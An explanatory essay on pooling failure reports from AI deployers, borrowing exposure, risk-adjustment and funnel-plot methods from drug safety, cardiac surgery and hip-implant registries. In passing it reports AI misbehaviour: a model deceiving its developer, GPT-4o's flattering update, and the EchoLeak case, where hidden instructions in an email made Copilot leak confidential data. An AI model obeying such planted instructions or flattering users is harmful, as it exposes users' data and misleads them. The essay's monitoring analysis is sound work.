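# Monitoring the failures of deployed AI systems across many deployers

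## What has to be counted, and why one deployer cannot see enough

Post-deployment monitoring means tracking how an AI system behaves once people rely on it. When many organisations run the same or similar systems, part of that work is pooling their records to find faults too rare for any one organisation to notice and to identify organisations with unusual failure rates. Aviation, nuclear power and drug safety have long done this. AI lacks both the institutions for consistent reporting and the methods for interpreting the reports, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

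A developer builds an AI model or system, and a deployer puts it to use. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. In 2024 the language app Duolingo Max ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, which made OpenAI the developer and Duolingo the deployer.

A failure is any occasion when a deployed system does not do what it should, whether or not harm follows. "Incident" is narrower, roughly a failure or misuse that causes harm or nearly does, but there is no agreement on exactly what it covers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced public collection, includes alleged harms and near-harms. The EU's AI Act counts only harm that has happened. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer before anyone has been harmed. The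 paper leaves open whether a fault that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many, but calculating a rate requires counting each occurrence separately.

Exposure is the number of opportunities for a failure, such as miles driven, scans read or tasks run. A registry records every use, or every case in a defined population, together with its outcome, so an analyst can calculate rates from it. An incident database holds only the reported events. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is an incident database despite its name. It catalogues publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools, and states that no count in it estimates incidence or vendor risk.

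### How failures turn into reports

One identity connects what happens to what reaches the record:

**expected reports = exposure × failure rate × reporting probability**

The reporting probability is the chance that a failure ends up in the record under analysis. For that to happen, someone or something must notice the failure, connect it to the AI system and report it, and whoever keeps the record must accept it. Detection is patchy even inside a company with its own monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

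Take two invented deployers of the same kind of system.

| | Deployer A | Deployer B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Failures per million uses | 20 | 50 |
| Failures that happen | 20 | 10 |
| Reporting probability | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Expected reports | 10 | 1 |
| Expected reports per million uses | 10 | 5 |

A looks ten times worse than B by raw count, although B's system fails 2.5 times as often. Dividing each count by exposure, the standard correction, still makes A look twice as bad, as the last row shows, because A catches half its failures and B catches a tenth. A ranking based on these rates would penalize the deployer with the better logs. B also has about a 37% chance of filing no reports, which would make its system appear to have no failures.

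Drug safety monitoring has long faced this problem. Regulatory guidance described in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that companies should not derive the frequency of a side effect from the rate of spontaneous reports. For checking whether chance explains a cluster of cases, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests repeating the calculation with the observed cases multiplied by up to ten, to allow for under-reporting. This crude correction is sensible when comparing one drug with a background rate, but it doesn't help compare A with B, because multiplying both counts by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

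Comparisons over time are somewhat safer. If a deployer's reporting probability stays constant, it cancels when the analyst divides this year's rate by last year's. Mengesha and colleagues build their method on this, and their example shows how misleading a raw count can be. They studied conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counted as harmful those in which the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. Matching entries for harmful conversations in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025. The researchers used user numbers, market shares and figures published by OpenAI to estimate that harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of 1.7, while the exposure (all conversations in which users sought such support) rose from about 4 million to 12 million. By these estimates, harm per conversation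 fell by almost half.

The direction of that result is less certain than it looks. No source gave the number of harmful conversations, so the researchers estimated it by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired responses that OpenAI's models gave in what the company called challenging conversations. They applied that share to every company's chatbot. The falling rate therefore comes largely from this input. In their own simulation, which made rough allowances for error, 58.6% of the weight fell on falling harm per use with rising exposure, 31.6% on no classification and 9.8% on a worsening rate.

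The probability that an incident has been reported also changes with time. Reports can arrive days to months after the event, so the most recent period looks slightly safer than it was until the late reports come in. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses a method from epidemiology to correct for this delay. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that databases built from news coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Comparing such databases with a mandatory record is the way to find out how much they miss.

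### The missing denominator

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of exposure figures the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, detection may have improved, or use may have doubled. Without a denominator, we can't tell these explanations apart. Santoro uses hiring as an example. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI shapes, which is the number needed to calculate a rate.

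Problems with failure rates often start with the choice of denominator. For AI in health care, Santoro lists three candidates: every model output, every documented decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Suppose a hospital links five adverse outcomes to AI in a month with 1,000 such encounters, 4,000 such decisions and 100,000 model outputs. It could correctly report 5 per thousand encounters, 1.25 per thousand decisions or 0.05 per thousand outputs, though a vendor would presumably prefer the lowest figure. Two hospitals that choose different units cannot compare their results. Even with the same unit, their cases may differ in difficulty. Hospital statisticians handle this with observed-to-expected ratios (failures seen divided by failures predicted) and funnel plots, which chart results against volume.

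The example of A and B suggests that the missing denominator, which Santoro treats as the central problem, is only half of it. The other half is the probability that a failure gets reported. Exposure can at least be metered, but estimating the reporting probability usually requires an independent check, such as inspecting a sample of uses whether or not anyone complained.

### What pooling adds

Suppose the reporting is perfect but the fault is rare. It occurs once in 100,000 uses, and twenty deployers each run the system 20,000 times. Each deployer should expect 0.2 failures, and has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one and about a 2% chance of seeing two or more.

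Two is a useful threshold because a single odd case is easy to dismiss as a user's mistake or a bad input, while a second similar case is a reason to investigate. The pooled record covers 400,000 uses, with four failures expected and about a 91% chance of at least two. Typically, three or four of the twenty organisations each record one strange event and have no reason to think it matters. There is about a 30% chance that at least one organisation sees a repeat, but the others learn nothing from it unless that organisation tells them.

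Incomplete reporting quickly reduces the chance that the pool receives at least two failures. That chance falls from 91% to 59% if half the failures are reported, and to 6% if a tenth are, which is hardly better than what one deployer with perfect records could manage alone. So a pool with large total exposure can be nearly worthless for finding rare faults if failures are badly reported.

The calculation assumes that failures occur independently and at the same rate everywhere. If only one deployer's configuration triggers a fault, all the resulting failures will occur there, and that deployer may well find the fault without help. The calculation also assumes that whoever reads the pooled reports can recognise when two describe the same fault. This is difficult if twenty organisations each describe a wrong answer differently, and Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of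 the competing classification schemes to the whole AI Incident Database.

A deployer that has seen no failures can still estimate an upper limit on their probability. Surgeons faced the same problem during the boom in keyhole surgery, when some claimed complication rates of zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of a formula they credit to Hanley, now known as the rule of three. If *n* cases pass without the event and *n* exceeds 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. If the true probability is *p*, the chance of *n* cases in a row without the event is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3.

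A deployer with 20,000 clean uses can therefore exclude, at that level of confidence, only failure rates above 15 per 100,000. The fault in the example has a rate of 1 per 100,000, so 82% of deployers with 20,000 uses would have a clean record despite it. A clean record over the pooled 400,000 uses would lower the limit to 0.75 per 100,000, which is low enough to exclude the fault.

The rule holds only if someone would have noticed the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper from medicine, tells reviewers to ask of any claim of zero events how thorough the search was, how many patients it covered, and for how long. If a deployer catches only a tenth of its failures, the limit becomes roughly 3 divided by a tenth of *n*, or 150 per 100,000 for the deployer with 20,000 uses. The limit is also less reliable when tasks repeat, since 20,000 runs of nearly the same task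 are not 20,000 independent trials.

### Who holds the evidence

After finding a fault, an investigator still has to attribute it, which means deciding whether the failure stems from the model, a particular version of it, the deployer's set-up, the user or the setting. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records an investigator would need to test each kind of explanation. Their list, regrouped by source, is roughly as follows.

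| Source | Example | Evidence | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Training feedback that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones | Training data and methods | Developer |
| Version | An update that changes behaviour | Change logs, exact version numbers | Developer |
| Deployer's set-up | A misleading standing instruction, or more tool access than the task needs | Instructions, surrounding code, permissions, activity logs | Deployer |
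| User | An ambiguous request | Prompts, account settings, installed software | Deployer for prompts, user for the rest |
| Setting | A web page with hidden malicious instructions | Retrieved content, state and errors of outside tools | Deployer in part, tool suppliers |

Even complete records of a failure may not be enough to establish its cause. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. OpenAI had all the records, but could say only that several changes that each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination.

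Finding the cause is much harder for outsiders. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the vulnerability and Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories describe what happened, but Ezell and colleagues could only list candidate causes, among them weak filtering around the model and the model's failure to tell the attacker's commands from the user's. An investigator would need activity logs, the model's reasoning traces and the history of the defences to choose between these causes.

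Those logs are not kept indefinitely. Ezell and colleagues give Anthropic's default retention period as 30 days, with up to two years for detected violations of its usage policies, and some customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing. If the four failures in the pooling example were spread evenly over a year, they would be three months apart, and the first deployer's logs might well be deleted before a second deployer met the fault.

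Pooling reports from many deployers helps trace failures to their causes. A deployer that runs one model version in one configuration has nothing to compare it with, however good its logs are. If deployers with different configurations but the same model version see the same failure, the version is a likely cause. If only one deployer in twenty sees it, the cause is more likely to be that deployer's set-up, users or setting.

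Different parties hold the information about exposure and about failures. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) traces this division along the supply chain. The model host, often a cloud company, can count how much a model is used and in which industries. The application's developer sees what people use it for. News of harm may come from someone who never used the system, such as a rejected job applicant. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop use "interconnected" to describe monitoring that links these kinds of information to each other and then to specific remedies. This is harder for models with freely downloadable weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can host them.

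Joining the records also means asking companies for figures they would rather keep private. Stein and colleagues point out that figures on usage by sector could show competitors where the gaps in the market are. An earlier essay, *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), contrasts this reticence with card payments, where providers continuously pass anonymised data to the UK's Office for National Statistics. Commercial sensitivity evidently does not always prevent sharing, though card companies had a government statistics office to give the data to.

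The US government's survey of the field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), found the same obstacle. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops in April and May 2025. It gives total workshop attendance as over 250, although the figures for the separate workshops add up to 216. One gap it lists is an "immature information sharing ecosystem". Attendees did not know where to report a model's misbehaviour as distinct from an ordinary security flaw, and one asked, "How do we share incidents across the industry to collectively improve?" The report also lists competitive pressure as a barrier. Attendees cited a lack of incentives to report incidents, relevant information that is proprietary, and a habit of moving fast even in high-consequence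 domains.

The organisers recorded this testimony in notes and sorted it by theme. It shows that practitioners regard secrecy and competition as obstacles, but it includes no estimate of how many failures go unshared as a result. The complaint does fit the incentives, since a deployer that shares its failures bears the embarrassment alone while its rivals also benefit.

Another attendee asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" With a shared model, it may be a company that has neither the usage figures nor the failure reports. Anyone pooling failures, whether of hip implants or of robotaxis, has to establish who can act on the findings, what the denominator is, and who holds the data.

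## Hospital death rates: adjusting for volume and difficulty

Hospitals have spent decades working out how to compare organisations with different sizes and caseloads, largely because of deaths after heart surgery. Between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England than would have died at a typical unit, according to the BRI Inquiry's *Final Report* (2001). The death rate was probably double the national one. Bristol's doctors kept records, sent yearly returns to a national register and received national figures back, but no outside body was responsible for reviewing the data. The national advisory group for specialist services thought the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons were monitoring quality, while the College thought the group or the hospital trust was. Some of the doctors blamed case mix,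 meaning that Bristol's patients were sicker to begin with, but the Inquiry concluded that this could not account for the difference.

New York faced a similar problem in 1988, when the state's health commissioner saw large differences between hospitals in deaths after heart surgery. Nobody could say how much came from sicker patients and how much from worse care, so the state set up a clinical registry to find out. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) reports that in December 1990 the state began publishing each hospital's raw and risk-adjusted death rates for coronary artery bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked heart arteries. Rates for individual surgeons followed in 1992. In Massachusetts, a heart-surgery programme had to suspend its work temporarily after being a high-mortality outlier for several years running, according to *Evaluation of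 an automated safety surveillance system*.

### Expected failures

A raw failure rate penalises whoever takes the hard cases. Risk adjustment corrects for this by estimating how many failures an average organisation would have had with the same cases. An analyst pools the records of all the organisations and fits a model, usually a logistic regression, that turns the recorded features of a case into a probability of failure, *p*. For a surgical patient those features might be age, other illnesses and the urgency of the operation. Adding up the probabilities for every case an organisation handled gives its expected number of failures:

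**E = Σp**

The observed-to-expected ratio, O/E, is the number of observed failures, O, divided by E. A ratio of 1 means the organisation did as well as the average for cases like its own. When the failures are deaths, hospital statisticians call the ratio the standardised mortality ratio and often multiply it by 100.

Suppose hard tasks fail 2% of the time across all deployers of an AI system, and easy tasks 0.2%. Deployers C and D each run 10,000 tasks and have 100 failures.

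| | Deployer C | Deployer D |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Easy tasks | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Expected failures on hard tasks | 160 | 40 |
| Expected failures on easy tasks | 4 | 16 |
| Expected failures in total (E) | 164 | 56 |
| Observed failures (O) | 100 | 100 |
| O/E | 0.61 | 1.79 |

C and D both have a raw failure rate of 1%. After adjustment, C has about 40% fewer failures than expected for its caseload, and D has about 80% more than expected for its own.

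Spiegelhalter (1999), in *An initial synthesis of statistical sources*, made this kind of calculation for the Bristol Inquiry with much cruder data, which let him adjust only for the type of operation, the child's broad age group and the period. In national hospital records from 1991 to March 1995, Bristol's death rate across all open-heart operations on children was 14%, against an age-adjusted 7% in eleven other centres. He estimated that Bristol's 62 deaths were 34 more than a typical centre would have had with the same workload, which makes O/E about 2.2.

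Spiegelhalter removed Bristol from the data before estimating the typical death rate. This would matter even more for AI, where one deployer may account for most of the use. For example, a deployer might handle 80% of all tasks, with the same mix as everyone else, and fail twice as often. If the analyst leaves it in the pool, it largely sets the average it is compared with, so its O/E is only 1.11 and every other deployer's is 0.56. Removing it first gives its correct O/E of 2. If no comparable deployers remain, the analyst needs an outside benchmark, such as human drivers for robotaxis.

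### Why the ratios do not make a ranking

Each ratio in the table compares a deployer with average performance on that deployer's own mix of tasks, so the ratios do not show that D is three times as bad as C.

Suppose instead that C and D both fail on 1.5% of hard tasks, which is better than average, and on 0.4% of easy ones, which is worse. C would have 128 failures against 164 expected, a ratio of 0.78, and D would have 62 against 56, a ratio of 1.11. C looks better than average and D looks worse, although a user with any given task would do equally well with either. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) gives an example in which two hospitals with the same death rate for each type of patient get ratios of 105 and 112.

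The textbook remedy is direct standardisation, which applies each organisation's own failure rates to one common caseload. O/E is a form of indirect standardisation. If the common caseload is half hard and half easy, C and D both have a standardised failure rate of 0.95%. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015), a study of the US government's Hospital Compare figures, concludes that public reports should use directly standardised rates instead of indirect ones.

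Direct standardisation can also mislead, because some organisations have no cases of some types. Nicholl and colleagues describe a hospital that admits no children and has death rates 20% higher than its rival's for both adults and the elderly. The method nevertheless rates it 20% better, because it in effect counts the missing children as patients who all survived. They propose sorting cases by predicted risk instead of by type, into about ten bands, so that nearly every organisation has some cases in each band. The analyst then applies each organisation's rates in those bands to a common distribution of risk. They tried this on about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals, and the results were very close to the ordinary O/E ratios.

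The objection to ranking by O/E is correct in principle but made little difference among general hospitals, which treat broadly similar ranges of patients. AI deployers' tasks could vary much more. A law firm and an airline may run the same model but have hardly any tasks in common. An O/E ratio can still show whether the law firm does worse than average on legal work, if enough other deployers do legal work, but ranking the law firm above or below the airline would mean very little.

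### Volume and the funnel plot

A ratio also needs to be read together with the amount of data behind it. Ten failures against 5 expected is a ratio of 2.0, while 250 against 200 is only 1.25, yet the second is much stronger evidence of a problem. If failures occur independently, their number follows roughly a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, with a standard deviation of √E. The distance from expectation, in standard deviations, is therefore

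**z = (O − E) / √E**

This is 2.24 for the smaller organisation and 3.54 for the larger one.

Spiegelhalter turned this into a chart in *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2004). For O/E, the chart has E on the horizontal axis and O/E on the vertical axis, with a horizontal line at 1 and control limits at 1 ± 1.96/√E and 1 ± 3.09/√E. An organisation whose true ratio is 1 has a 5% chance of falling outside the inner pair and a 0.2% chance of falling outside the outer pair, so these are called the 95% and 99.8% limits. The limits narrow as E grows, so the chart looks like a funnel on its side.

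| Expected failures | 95% limits for O/E | 99.8% limits for O/E |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 to 1.88 | 0 to 2.38 |
| 20 | 0.56 to 1.44 | 0.31 to 1.69 |
| 50 | 0.72 to 1.28 | 0.56 to 1.44 |
| 200 | 0.86 to 1.14 | 0.78 to 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 0.90 to 1.10 |

The ratio of 2.0 at E = 5 is inside the 99.8% limits, but the ratio of 1.25 at E = 200 is outside them. C and D from the earlier table are both far outside the limits, on opposite sides.

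These approximate formulas are inaccurate at small volumes. They put an organisation with 10 failures against 5 expected just outside the 95% limits. The exact Poisson probability of 10 or more failures is 3.2%, more than the 2.5% allowed for the upper tail, so the organisation belongs inside. It would need 14 failures to cross an exact 99.8% limit, not the 12 that the table implies. *Specifying the Probability Characteristics of Funnel Plot Control Limits* (Manktelow and Seaton, 2012) points out that no limit can have exactly the intended probability of a false alarm, because failures come in whole numbers.

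The funnel also shows why league tables mislead. Small organisations' rates scatter widely by chance, so lists of the ten worst and ten best deployers would both tend to contain mostly small ones.

### More variation than chance explains

The plain funnel assumes that every ordinary organisation has a true ratio of exactly 1, but the true ratios of ordinary hospitals vary. In a funnel plot of emergency readmissions to English hospitals from the early 2000s, most hospitals lay outside the 99.8% limits, so the plot was no use for finding the abnormal ones. This excess spread is called overdispersion. It usually comes from many small differences in patients, record-keeping and local practice that the risk model leaves out.

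One correction widens all the limits by the same proportion. The analyst estimates the ratio of the real variance to the Poisson variance, roughly by averaging z² across the organisations. Before averaging, the analyst pulls in the most extreme values so that true outliers do not inflate the estimate. The analyst then divides every z by the square root of the ratio. With a ratio of 4, the larger organisation's z of 3.54 drops to 1.77, which is inside even the 95% limits.

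Another correction assumes that each organisation has its own true ratio and that these ratios scatter around the average. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* gives the resulting limits on a logarithmic scale. At the 99.8% level, and with the average ratio at 1, they are

**log(O/E) = ± 3.09 × √(τ² + 1/E)**

where τ is the standard deviation of the true log ratios. As E grows, 1/E shrinks to nothing but τ² stays, so the funnel stops narrowing. If τ is 0.1, the limits never get closer than about 0.73 and 1.36, however much data an organisation has.

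At E = 200 the two corrections nearly agree, since the second gives a z of 1.82. At E = 10,000 they differ widely. The variance factor of 4 flags any ratio above 1.06, while the model with τ = 0.1 flags only ratios above 1.36. Large AI deployers could easily have that many expected failures, so the choice between two reasonable-looking formulas might determine whether any of them is ever flagged. The same problem has arisen with England's official hospital mortality indicator. Significance's *Stafford Hospital* notes that the number of hospital trusts flagged differs considerably between the two approaches to setting the limits.

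Both corrections treat unexplained variation as normal without establishing that it is harmless. If half of all deployers gave a model badly written standing instructions, failure rates would spread out, the limits would widen, and those deployers would fall inside the funnel. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* therefore recommends statistical correction only as a last resort, after a search for the missing risk factors. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, a Dutch study of intensive care units from 2013 to 2023, warns that systematic differences may remain among units inside the widened limits. Being inside the funnel means only that the data do not identify an organisation as an outlier, and does not establish that it performs normally.

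### Shrinkage

A customer choosing between deployers wants a best guess at each one's true ratio, and the raw O/E is a bad guess when volume is low. Shrinkage pulls it toward the average. In the simplest version, the gamma-Poisson model, the analyst describes the spread of true ratios by a gamma distribution centred on 1 and combines it with the observed count. If the distribution carries as much weight as ten expected failures, the estimate is

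**(O + 10) / (E + 10)**

For the small organisation this is 20/15, so the estimate falls from 2.0 to 1.33. For the large one it is 260/210, so the estimate falls only from 1.25 to 1.24. The two estimates are now close, but the small organisation's is much less certain. The model gives it a 95% interval from 0.81 to 1.98, compared with 1.09 to 1.39 for the large organisation.

Using a weight of ten means assuming that the true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.32 across organisations. If the standard deviation were really 0.1, the weight would be 100 and the estimates would become 1.05 and 1.17, reversing the order of the two organisations. The analyst should therefore estimate the weight from the whole group of organisations.

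Shrinkage can also hide poor performance by small organisations. *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* (2007) points out that the standard hierarchical model, which shrinks estimates in this way, implicitly assumes that mortality does not depend on how many patients a hospital treats. In surgery it often does. Spiegelhalter later estimated that low case numbers contributed between 12% and 17% of the excess deaths at Bristol, a figure Bolsin cites in *Mortality and volume of cases in paediatric cardiac surgery*. If small deployers have less practice and smaller support teams, pulling them toward the overall average makes them look better than they are. Shrinking each one toward the average for deployers of similar size would be fairer, if there are enough of them to estimate that average.

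### False alarms among 200 organisations

Suppose a regulator puts 200 deployers on a funnel plot and all of them are ordinary. With 95% limits, about ten will fall outside by chance, five of them on the bad side. With 99.8% limits, the expected number falls to 0.4, and the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three. But if the regulator checks five kinds of failure every quarter, 99.8% limits produce about eight false alarms a year. Methods designed for continuous checking, such as CUSUM (a running score with an alarm threshold), deal more directly with the false alarms from repeated checks.

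Wider limits miss more real problems. A deployer that truly fails at twice the expected rate, with 5 failures expected, has only about a 14% chance of reaching the 14 failures needed to cross the exact 99.8% limit. British heart surgeons chose even wider limits when they first published individual results after Bristol. Their professional society listed a surgeon as acceptable if his or her death rate fell within the 99.99% limits around the national average, according to *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients*. On a Poisson calculation, a surgeon with four expected deaths would have needed fifteen to fail that test, so it protected surgeons from bad luck but can't have given patients much protection.

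Flagging a fixed number of hospitals is worse than using any of these limits. *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* reports the criticism that the US government, in its early hospital comparisons, labelled a predetermined number of hospitals as having quality problems, although the excess deaths could have been random. A published list of the worst 5% of deployers would have the same defect, because some deployers would be on it even if all were equally good.

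The right threshold depends on what happens to an organisation that crosses it. If the consequence is a phone call and a look at the logs, 95% limits and ten wasted calls may be acceptable. They would not be if the consequence were press coverage. Under Spiegelhalter's plan for the Bristol Inquiry, an exploratory analysis would first find possible divergences, a second stage would check whether the data were sound, and the search for causes would start only after that.

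### Hidden difficulty, upgraded risks and refused cases

Every organisation with a bad ratio can reply that its cases were harder than the records show. Spiegelhalter conceded that no statistical method can separate the effect of unmeasured differences between patients from the effect of the institution. But an analyst can calculate how large the hidden difference would have to be. Deployer D had 100 failures against 56 expected. For hidden difficulty in its hard tasks to explain all of the excess, those tasks would have to fail 4.2% of the time whichever deployer ran them, slightly more than double the usual 2%. D might be able to show that, but it would have to say what makes its hard tasks so unusual. Spiegelhalter judged Bristol's excess too large for the standard patient risk factors to explain. A ratio of 1.25 is much easier to explain by hidden difficulty, even when it is based on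 many failures, because a caseload could plausibly be 25% harder than the records show.

The organisations being compared usually supply the risk information too, so they can improve their ratios without performing any better. If D relabels 2,000 of its 8,000 easy tasks as hard, its expected failures rise from 56 to 92 and its O/E falls from 1.79 to 1.09. Relabelling about 450 more would take it below 1. A partial defence is to build the model from features that the system records automatically, such as the language and length of a request, and to audit samples of anything that staff enter by hand. A sudden rise in the share of hard tasks after publication begins also warrants a close look. Some relabelling is honest, though, because people record risks more completely once those records affect their ratios. For example, a hospital that had never recorded its patients' diabetes would previously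 have had an unfairly low E.

An organisation can also improve its figures by turning hard cases away. If surgeons refuse the sickest patients, the death rate among those they operate on will fall even if nobody operates any better. Researchers have argued for years about how much harm such refusals did in heart surgery. Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998) found large improvements in results after New York published its reports. But in a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said that because of the reports they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients.

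Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the denominator. They followed about 1.77 million elderly patients admitted to US hospitals with heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they later had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little opportunity to choose these patients. Pennsylvania had begun publishing similar reports in November 1992, nearly two years after New York. The researchers compared trends in these two states with trends in the others.

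Publication changed who got surgery. Bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, judged by their use of hospitals in the previous year, while heart attack patients as a whole did not. More heart attack patients had bypass operations, but the increase was entirely among the healthier ones. Patients who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack did worse. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and their rate of further heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from a base of 5.5%. The death rate among all heart attack patients rose by an estimated 0.45 points, from a base of 33%, but this increase was at best marginally significant.

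Then they repeated the analysis on bypass patients alone, as the earlier studies had done, and mortality fell by about one percentage point, close to what Peterson and colleagues had found. Both sides can be right about their own numbers, because results improved among patients who had the operation but not among all the patients who might have needed it.

It seems fairly well established that surgeons avoided risky patients, since both their survey answers and the records of who had surgery show it. It is less certain that publication did more harm than good. Only two states had introduced these reports, so anything else that changed in their cardiac care at the same time could be mistaken for an effect of publication. The study by Dranove and colleagues covers at most four years, and they accept that surgeons might improve or leave the field over a longer period. They also found a benefit,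 in that sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals. Other studies found no effect in either direction. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, includes one from Cleveland, where mortality fell no faster under public reporting than in the rest of the state. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) reports modest improvements in some outcomes alongside avoidance of high-risk patients, but it is a narrative review that did not formally assess how reliable each study was.

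Risk adjustment removes the incentive to refuse hard cases only if the risk model predicts a high enough failure rate for the hardest ones. Suppose hard tasks fail 2% of the time overall, but a tenth of them fail 11% of the time and the rest 1%, and the two groups look the same in the data. An average deployer with C's caseload has 164 failures against 164 expected. If its staff can recognise the very hard tasks and pass all 800 of them to people, it will have 76 failures against 148 expected. Its O/E falls from 1.00 to 0.51, although the system handles the remaining tasks as it did before.

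Passing those tasks to people may be excellent practice, but a deployer that simply refuses them improves its ratio just as much. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals report on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who had an operation. The equivalent for AI would be to report on every request that arrives, including what happened to those the system declined or handed over.

### What a deployer would have to log

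To calculate an O/E ratio that stands up to these objections, an AI deployer would need to keep roughly the following for each request.

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The request itself, whether or not anyone complained | Gives the exposure over which to sum *p* |
| Features fixed before the system acts, such as type of task, language and length | Predict *p* |
| Outcome, under a shared definition and within a fixed period | Gives O |
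| Whether the system declined the request or passed it to a person | Reveals avoidance |
| Who or what assigned each difficulty label, and when | Reveals upgraded coding |
| Model version and the deployer's configuration | Help to explain an excess once found |

The last row should be left out of the calculation of *p* when the purpose is to compare deployers. If badly written instructions double the failure rate and the model adjusts for them, the deployer that wrote them gets a ratio of 1, even though its instructions caused the extra failures. The difficulty score should include only factors that arrive with the request.

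Outcomes are the hardest item on the list. New York's heart-surgery figures count deaths from any cause within 30 days or during the same hospital stay, whichever is longer (*Association Between Cardiac Surgeons' Number of Years in Practice and Surgical Outcomes*). An AI system's wrong answers are easier to miss than deaths, which are officially recorded. A deployer that catches only a tenth of its system's wrong answers will report a tenth of its true O/E. To avoid this, deployers would have to inspect a random sample of tasks, using the same rules everywhere, and calculate both O and E from that sample.

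This is practical for common failures. If tasks fail 1.1% of the time on average, inspecting about 4,500 of them gives an E of 50, which is enough to detect a ratio above 1.44 with the 99.8% limits. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, the same precision requires 500,000 inspections, which few deployers could carry out unless software did most of the checking.

Once the deployers agree on how to sort tasks into difficulty bands, each needs to submit only two counts per band, the tasks it inspected and the failures it found. C and D would each submit four counts. The deployers would not have to exchange the requests themselves.

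## Hip implants and artery-closure devices: product or user, and how soon

When many hospitals implant the same device, researchers can pool their records to compare products as well as hospitals, as long as every record identifies the device. Joint registries have worked this way since Sweden's began in 1979.

Australia's registry began collecting data in September 1999. It records each joint replacement and any later revision, which is an operation to remove, replace or add a component. Zhou, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Data Resource Profile*, report that it covers over 99% of the country's joint replacements, more than two million so far. Hospital staff fill in paper forms at the time of surgery and post them every month, and the registry checks them against hospital and health department records.

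### The ASR hip

DePuy, a division of Johnson & Johnson, introduced its ASR hip in Australia in 2003. The first version capped the worn head of the thigh bone, a procedure surgeons call resurfacing. A conventional version, which replaced the head, followed in 2004. In both, a metal ball moved against a metal cup. Most of the dates below come from *What is happening with hip replacement?* by Graves (2011), who directed the registry. The date of the British warning comes from *Recall of medical devices*, a notice from Singapore's regulator, the Health Sciences Authority.

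| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | The Australian registry publishes concerns about the resurfacing version |
| 2007 | The registry names the resurfacing version an outlier |
| 2008 and 2009 | The registry names both versions outliers |
| December 2009 | DePuy withdraws both from the Australian market |
| May 2010 | The registry for England and Wales warns the UK regulator about ASR cups |
| August 2010 | DePuy recalls both versions worldwide |

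By the time of the Australian withdrawal, 5,577 patients there had received an ASR hip. The worldwide total was about 93,000. Six years after surgery, 13.6% of the conventional version and 11.1% of the resurfacing version had needed revision. The hazard ratio, the revision rate at any given time relative to the comparison hips, was 2.24 for the resurfacing version and, from 18 months onward, 4.92 for the conventional version. Even then, Graves wrote that nobody knew why the ASR failed so often. The registry data were still enough to attribute the failures to the product.

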